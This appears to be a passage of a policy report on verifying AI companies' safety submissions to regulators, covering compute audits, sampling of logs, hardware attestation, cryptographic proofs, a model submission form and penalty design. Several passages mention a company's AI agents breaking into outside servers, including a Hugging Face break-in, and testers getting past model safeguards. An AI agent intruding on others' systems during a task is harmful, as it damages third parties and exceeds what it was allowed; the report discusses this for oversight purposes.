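Computing records can reveal some missing runs. If a cloud provider billed the company for 1,000,000 hours of chip use and the log accounts for 920,000, the company has 80,000 hours to explain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of accounting for treaties between states, with power meters in data centres as one source of evidence, but warns that many of the technologies it discusses have yet to be built or stress-tested. The method is better at finding a secret training run than a secret test, because a 200-question test uses so little computing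 power that rounding in the records could hide it.

The timing of gaps in a log can be suspicious. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for shutdowns that coincided with local governments' own air pollution warnings. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI regulator could similarly check whether logging tends to fail just before a release, when a bad result would harm the company most.

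### Results with and without safeguards

A company can make a dangerous model look safe by reporting only how the model behaves with safeguards on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test both a version that refuses nothing and the version users will get. The first test estimates what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards. The second checks whether the safeguards work against ordinary requests and known tricks for bypassing them.

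They illustrated the idea with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough that it almost never refused. They then asked 39 questions that were more openly dangerous.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
| --- | --- | --- |
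| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 showed about the same level of dangerous knowledge, but o1 usually refused to help. If the limit for dangerous knowledge were 60%, OpenAI would have needed better safeguards for GPT-4o, while for o1 it would have needed mainly to prevent theft of the weights. Seeing this difference requires both the knowledge score and how often each model refused. Bowen and colleagues stress that their limits are arbitrary, and 39 questions are too few for a precise rate.

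In early 2025, companies' reports were hard to compare. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had published results for a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused. The refusal rate matters because refusals lower the score. If a model could answer 60% of the questions correctly but refuses 30% of the questions at random, it scores 42%.

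Testing a model without safeguards creates its own risk, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The company needs to secure the test environment more tightly when the model has fewer restrictions.

### Which incidents are missing?

A regulator can compare the company's list of incidents with records the company doesn't control, as HHS OIG did with hospital bills. Cloud providers log network traffic, and victims log activity on their servers. If these outsiders recorded 25 intrusions by the company's agents and the company listed only 15 of them, its list would omit 40% of the incidents visible to outsiders.

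The company should hand over its list before it learns what the outsiders have found. Otherwise, it could add only the cases it knows they found. It should also tell the authority which network addresses its agents used, because a victim often can't tell whose agent attacked it, as happened at Hugging Face.

Incidents inside the company leave no outside record. An authority could measure how well the company monitors for them by planting harmless imitations and counting how many the company reports.

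### How many records should an inspector check?

An inspector can check a random sample of records instead of the whole log. If 5% of the records are false, each random draw has a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that 59 draws all miss is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so a sample of 59 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one false one. The same sample size works whether the log contains ten thousand records or ten million.

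| Share of records that are false | Random records needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding no false records in a random sample of 59 is good evidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are false, but it doesn't show that every record is true. If a log of 10,000 records contains one false entry about a serious break-in, a sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including it. The inspector should check every record of the most serious kinds and sample the rest.

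The calculation fails if the company can leave records out. Suppose it ran 1,000 tests and 50 gave alarming results. If it logged only the other 950, the inspector could read every record and find nothing wrong.

Sampling also fails if the inspector can't recognise a false record. If an inspector spots only one false record in five, a 5% rate of false records is as hard to detect as a 1% rate would be for a perfect inspector. The chance of finding a problem in 59 records falls from 95% to 45% (1 − 0.99^59), and the inspector would need 299 records to get back to 95%. If false records look exactly like true ones, no sample is large enough. Rerunning the sampled tests helps more than reading their records, although variation between runs can still hide a small exaggeration.

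### How hardware attestation works

An authority may not want to show its secret questions to the company, and the company won't want to hand over its weights. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, lets them run the test without either. Hardware attestation is the chip's signed report of what software is running there. Trask and colleagues explain the process, which works roughly as follows:

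1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses it to sign reports, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs a report containing the fingerprints.
3. The company and the authority each compare this report with the software they agreed to run. Where that software is public, anyone can rebuild it and calculate what its fingerprint should be.
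4. If everything matches, the company sends in the encrypted model and the authority sends in the encrypted questions.
5. The test runs, the overall score comes out, and the enclave shuts down.

The enclave can also sign a certificate that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting these certificates in a public log. If the company later also serves the model from an enclave, users can confirm that their answers come from the tested model.

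The technology is close to practical use. Schnabl and colleagues' 2025 prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost almost 22 times as much as running the model normally on a graphics chip. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had measured a slowdown on newer chips of only 1–3% with good settings and 30–40% with poor ones (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this field, and they tested speed but not security.

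In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first such test to protect both a company's private model and another organisation's private questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model much less capable than Google's best, and it ran on a single chip. A similar trial in 2024 used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five questions.

Attestation still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever controls the data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, published in 2025, that extract secrets through a device inserted between a computer's memory and its slot. Guards can keep outsiders away from the machine, but not the data centre's owner. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned both the model and the data centre, which was reasonable for a trial. But a regulator that suspects a company of cheating should run the enclave somewhere the company doesn't control.

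### How cryptographic proofs work

A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which binds it to specific weights without revealing anything about them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that this prevents a company from passing an audit with one model and then using another. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the company needs to make the commitment only once, when it publishes the model, and can reuse it in later audits.

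The authority then sends a question, and the company returns the model's answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. To make the proof, the company turns the calculation into a long chain of equations, which the authority checks at random points that the company can't predict. Any error spreads across so many points that a wrong answer will almost certainly fail, even though the authority checks very few of them and never sees the weights.

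These proofs are still far too slow for large models. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) found that a leading method took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-2, about 1,560 times as long as the same machine would take to generate them. Their own method was up to 6.84 times faster, but proving would still take hundreds of times as long as generating.

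For larger models, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that needs 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters (weights). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites another that takes about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes per answer, proving one answer to each of 200 questions would take 50 hours. Frontier models are much larger, and an agent may work on a single task for hours.

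Anchuri and colleagues propose checking only a few random paths through the calculation, which takes milliseconds. In their experiments, the method caught every substitution of a clearly different model. However, it gives less certainty than a full proof and reveals some information about the weights. It could suit repeated checks, since a company that cheats often would eventually fail one.

For now, attestation is the better choice for large models, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also concludes. Proofs about how a company trained its model are even less mature, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as needing more research and development.

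Both methods can show that a particular model gave particular answers to particular questions, but not that the questions measured the real danger or that the company made a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities. They also can't rule out that the company ran the test many times and requested a certificate only for a favorable result.

### A model submission

A standard form would make it harder to leave things out. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the documentation of 500 popular downloadable models. Many safety sections included a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no explanation of how anyone had tested it.

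The following example submission comes from the invented company described earlier, whose biology test had 200 questions and a danger threshold of 50%. This time the company allows the model ten attempts per question and reports everything.

| Field | Example entry | How to check it | Checkable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested system | Fingerprints of weights, instructions, filters and settings | Compare with the released system | Yes |
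| Test plan | Filed on March 1, before testing; 200 questions; threshold 50% | Compare with the registered fingerprint | Yes, except for secret earlier tests |
| Runs | 14, of which 3 abandoned | Sealed log, random sample, computing records | Partly; a small unlogged run could escape |
| Elicitation | 10 attempts per question, web search, 400 staff hours | Logs and an independent rerun | Effort mostly; whether it was enough is judgement |
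| Score without safeguards | 57%; refused 1% of questions | Rerun or attestation | Yes |
| Compliance with safeguards on | 2% of dangerous requests; 15% when testers tried to get past the safeguards | Rerun with new requests | Yes, for the methods tried |
| Contrary evidence | One of seven evaluators thinks a specialist could get 70% | Staff interviews and internal messages | Partly |
| Incidents | 6, with the dates they happened, were found and were reported | Records of victims and cloud providers | Partly; internal incidents are harder |
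| Monitoring | All evaluations; 20% of training | Logs and planted incidents | Mostly |
| Relevance of the test | Why these questions represent the skills an attacker needs | Expert review | Judgement |
| Conclusion | Over the threshold; safe to release only with safeguards | Expert review | Judgement |

The authority can still check the facts behind the last two fields. If the company argues that amateurs would fail at the laboratory work even with the model's help, it should say whether it has tested this with amateurs.

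## How large should the penalties be, and when do they backfire?

A fine deters a company from misleading regulators only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is larger than what the company gains. California's $1 million limit is probably hundreds of times too small to outweigh a month's delay in releasing a leading AI model. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover is roughly the right size. But heavy penalties can lead companies to say less or avoid looking for problems, so it matters exactly what the law punishes.

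### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as a choice like any other. In his model, a person commits an offence if it brings more expected utility (average satisfaction, allowing for the risk) than the alternatives:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment in money, Y is the offender's income including the proceeds of the offence, and U is the satisfaction from an income. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the formula simplifies to Y − p × f. If misleading a regulator adds G to the company's income, doing so is profitable whenever G is larger than p × f. The fine must therefore be larger than G ÷ p to deter the company.

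If authorities detect one third of misleading conduct, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for fraud at large US companies, the fine has to be at least three times the gain. If they punish only half of the cases they detect, it has to be at least six times.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Largest gain it deters at one-third detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.33 million |
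| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act, company with €20 billion turnover | €600 million | €200 million |

At a detection rate of one third, the EU's maximum fine deters gains of up to 1% of turnover, whatever the company's size. Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI safety reports. If it were 10%, the €600 million fine would deter gains of only up to €60 million.

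Better detection can only partly make up for a small fine. Even if California caught every false statement, its fine would deter only those that gain a company less than $1 million. Becker noted that judges commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters people more than a harsher punishment. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. A company that dislikes risk would respond more to a 10% larger fine than to a 10% higher detection rate.

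### What a month's delay is worth

An AI company that gets a bad test result may have to postpone a release. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argued in June that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. After that, competitors catch up and profits shrink, so every week of delay is expensive.

Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of what a delay would cost. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. A delay would mainly cost the company growth, because customers would keep paying for older models. Its annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue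 as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That figure had risen by $10 billion in one month, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), which adds about $0.83 billion to monthly sales.

Suppose a late release holds this growth back by a month, and Anthropic then catches up immediately. It loses $0.83 billion in sales but spends less on running its models. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on computing to serve its users. If Anthropic similarly keeps a third of its sales after computing costs, the delay costs it about $0.28 billion. If it needs three months to catch up, the loss after computing costs is about $0.83 billion.

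If a third of violations were detected, the fine would have to be between about $0.83 billion and $2.5 billion to outweigh these amounts. Anthropic's third-quarter sales correspond to about $67 billion a year, and 3% of that is $2 billion, which is within the range. The bottom of the range is more than 800 times California's limit.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Some of Anthropic's growth would have happened without a new model, and its profit margin may differ from OpenAI's in 2025. But a company that releases a model late might permanently lose some customers to a competitor.

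The EU's limit on fines also depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it can be too low for a fast-growing company. Anthropic reported that its revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). A company that kept up that pace for a year would more than quadruple its sales (1.45^4 = 4.4), and its maximum fine would be less than a quarter of what its current sales suggest.

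### Why large fines can fail to deter

Some companies can't pay a large fine. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) assumes that a fine can't exceed the offender's wealth. If regulators detect one-third of violations, no fine can deter a start-up worth $50 million from a violation that would gain it more than about $17 million. The largest developers could pay a large fine. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

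Authorities may also impose much less than the maximum. The European Commission's fines on Facebook, General Electric, Sigma-Aldrich and Kingspan were between 5% and 50% of the limit for a single breach. If the Commission imposed 30% of a €600 million limit on an AI company, the fine would deter gains only up to €60 million.

A fine large enough to deter a company may not deter its managers, because the shareholders pay it. Suppose a manager gets a $2 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and must repay it only if someone exposes the false report that made the on-time release possible. With a one-third chance of detection, the manager still gains $1.33 million on average, even if the company could lose billions. Many managers will also have changed jobs by the time anyone discovers the problem.

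### Making executives sign

Accounting law deals with this problem by making named executives responsible for the company's reports. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's chief executive and finance chief must certify each quarterly and annual report. Knowingly certifying a report that breaks the rules can bring a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the executive did so wilfully.

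It's hard to tell how well certification works. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Dyck and colleagues' estimates of securities fraud fell by about half between 2000–2001 and 2004–2005, but the economy changed over those years and auditors became stricter after Enron, so certification may have had little to do with the drop.

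Requiring proof of what an executive knew also gives executives a reason to avoid finding out. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses this by making them certify that they have set up controls that bring them important information. A similar rule might have helped at OpenAI, where staff missed the significance of early warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

An AI executive could reasonably certify that an evaluation submission includes every contrary result the company has found, and that the list of incidents is complete as far as the company's searches show. Honestly certifying that a model is safe would be much harder.

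### Discounts for companies that confess

Kaplow and Shavell show that a company that cares about average profit will confess to a violation if the reduced fine for confessing is no larger than the full fine multiplied by the detection rate. If the full fine is €600 million and the detection rate is one-third, staying quiet costs €200 million on average, so the company will confess only if the reduced fine is €200 million or less.

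| Fine for companies that confess | Does the company confess? | Largest gain deterred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €300 million | No | €200 million |
| €190 million | Yes | €190 million |
| €60 million | Yes | €60 million |

A reduced fine of €190 million works well because the company confesses and the fine deters almost as much as the full one. The authority also saves money, since it only needs to investigate companies that haven't confessed. A reduced fine of €60 million is too low, because a company could mislead the regulator to gain €100 million, confess afterwards and keep €40 million.

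Discounts for confessing do nothing if the authority never checks, because a company with no chance of getting caught would refuse to pay even €1 to confess. California's discount could hardly matter either. If one-third of violations are detected, staying quiet about one costs at most $0.33 million in penalties on average, and the bad publicity from confessing could easily cost an AI company more than that.

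The economist Robert Innes pointed out in 1999 that when a company can still repair the harm, confession has the added benefit that repairs begin even in cases the authority would never have discovered. This applies to stolen model weights or an agent that has broken into someone's server, because the victim can act only after learning what happened.

However, the theory assumes that offenders know what they have done. A discount can't persuade an AI company to report an incident it hasn't noticed.

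### Evidence from cartels and polluters

In 1993 the US Justice Department began giving automatic immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation had started. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose around the time of the change and then fell below its earlier level. This is consistent with the programme first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, though some cartels may also have become better at hiding.

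Cartel leniency works partly because members fear that another member will confess first. An AI company usually has no partner that could do this, but its employees or victims could report the problem. If the authority offered the penalty discount only until someone else reported it, the company would have a reason to disclose quickly.

The EPA's audit policy is more like AI safety reporting, because it applies to individual companies that find their own violations. The agency normally waives the punitive part of the fine if a company discovers a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. It can still make the company pay back what it saved by breaking the rules, which prevents companies from keeping those savings by reporting the violation later.

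*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them. Together, these results suggest that a discount for AI companies would need to be backed by serious inspections, and might still not get them to disclose their worst incidents.

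### How heavy penalties can reduce disclosure

Heavy fines also worry honest companies, because regulators and courts make mistakes. If an authority wrongly judged 2% of honest reports to be misleading and imposed a €600 million fine each time, an honest company would lose an average of €12 million per report. It could reduce this risk by publishing less or using vague language, as lawyers such as Pao and colleagues already recommend.

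A company might also avoid looking for problems. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and reporting it would delay a release and cost the company $300 million. Running the test and reporting any danger it reveals then costs $60 million on average. A heavy fine for hiding bad results makes the test less attractive, because the company can no longer run it and ignore what it finds. If the law punishes only companies that knew of the danger, not testing may be the cheapest choice.

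But heavy liability can also make documents longer. US companies that sell shares to the public can be liable for leaving out important risks, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* shows how much they disclose in response. These pages may not be very informative, however. Mowshowitz describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate, and thinks Anthropic's played down the danger of AI. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, since securities law is meant to protect investors.

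### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, shows how severe consequences can affect a company's judgement. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model became too capable before the safeguards were ready, but it could relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

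Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) explained that governments had been slow to act, that it might not be able to meet some of the future requirements alone, and that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high.

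Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one reason for it was that he had seen "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track, because the opposite conclusion would have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors continued. Karnofsky doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable decisions, but he expects honest risk reports to be easier to write without such consequences.

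Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post, argues that people relied on the company's old commitments and that it now offers only statements of intent. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

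Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, take a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a commitment it won't follow.

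Karnofsky's account is credible evidence that a company feels pressure to call a model safe when admitting danger would have severe consequences, although it comes from someone who wanted the policy changed. It isn't good evidence against fines for false reports. Under the old RSP, Anthropic would have faced severe consequences for truthfully saying that a model was too dangerous, whereas these fines punish companies for falsely denying it. If a government can block dangerous models, as the bills in Congress propose, companies will face the same pressure, and heavy fines for lying are one way to counteract it.

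The revision did come with more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the reports cover models it uses only internally if they add significant risk. But some of the old pressure may remain. Version 3.0 has a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. That threshold may have influenced how Anthropic worded its August statement that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, although an honest company could have written the same sentence.

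Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is a better test of how companies react to legal penalties. Anthropic released it to satisfy SB 53, just before the law made published frameworks binding, and kept the RSP as a separate voluntary policy. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls the compliance framework significantly thinner, because it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. Anthropic said that the RSP reflects what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law.

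Anthropic did this when the maximum fine was only $1 million, and it had publicly supported fines for companies that break their own frameworks, listing them among its reasons for endorsing SB 53. Its move looks like the retreat into vaguer commitments that opponents of heavy penalties predict, so keeping fines small is not enough to prevent such a retreat.

### Penalties for silence and for falsehood

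A law can limit vagueness by specifying the minimum a company must report. SB 53 doesn't do this. ARI, an advocacy group, points out that a company could comply by saying it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework, although it must publish a justification within 30 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

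Dean Ball has argued that this flexibility is a strength, because AI changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* partly supports this view, but argues that the companies shouldn't write the standards either. It suggests copying US accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules under the SEC's supervision.

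Requirements to report basic facts about each test should also go out of date more slowly than requirements to use particular safeguards, because a company can report those facts whichever test it uses.

Good-faith protection reduces the risk to honest companies, but it can also protect companies that engage in wishful thinking. A sensible rule would protect a company only if it had reported the evidence against its conclusion, such as the evaluator's higher rerun score in the invented biology case.

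Finally, the law could set separate fines for leaving out a required result and for falsifying one. A regulator can see immediately that a required field is blank, so the fine for this doesn't have to be three times the gain. For example, if a truthful report would delay a release at a cost of $300 million, the fine for leaving out the result wouldn't have to be $900 million.

| What the company does | Cost | Chance of paying it | Average cost |
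| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the true result | $300 million delay | 100% | $300 million |
| Leaves the result blank | $400 million fine | 100% | $400 million |
| Reports a false result | $1.5 billion fine | One third | $500 million |

Reporting the truth costs a company the least. If it still refuses to do so, leaving the field blank costs it less than lying, and the blank at least gives the regulator a reason for concern. Similarly, if a required test costs a company $60 million on average, a fine slightly above $60 million is enough to deter it from skipping the test, provided that the regulator notices every missing test.

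Incidents need different treatment because a regulator that receives no report can't tell whether anything happened, as the EPA's case against DuPont illustrates. A company that knowingly fails to report an incident should therefore face the same fine as one that files a false report.
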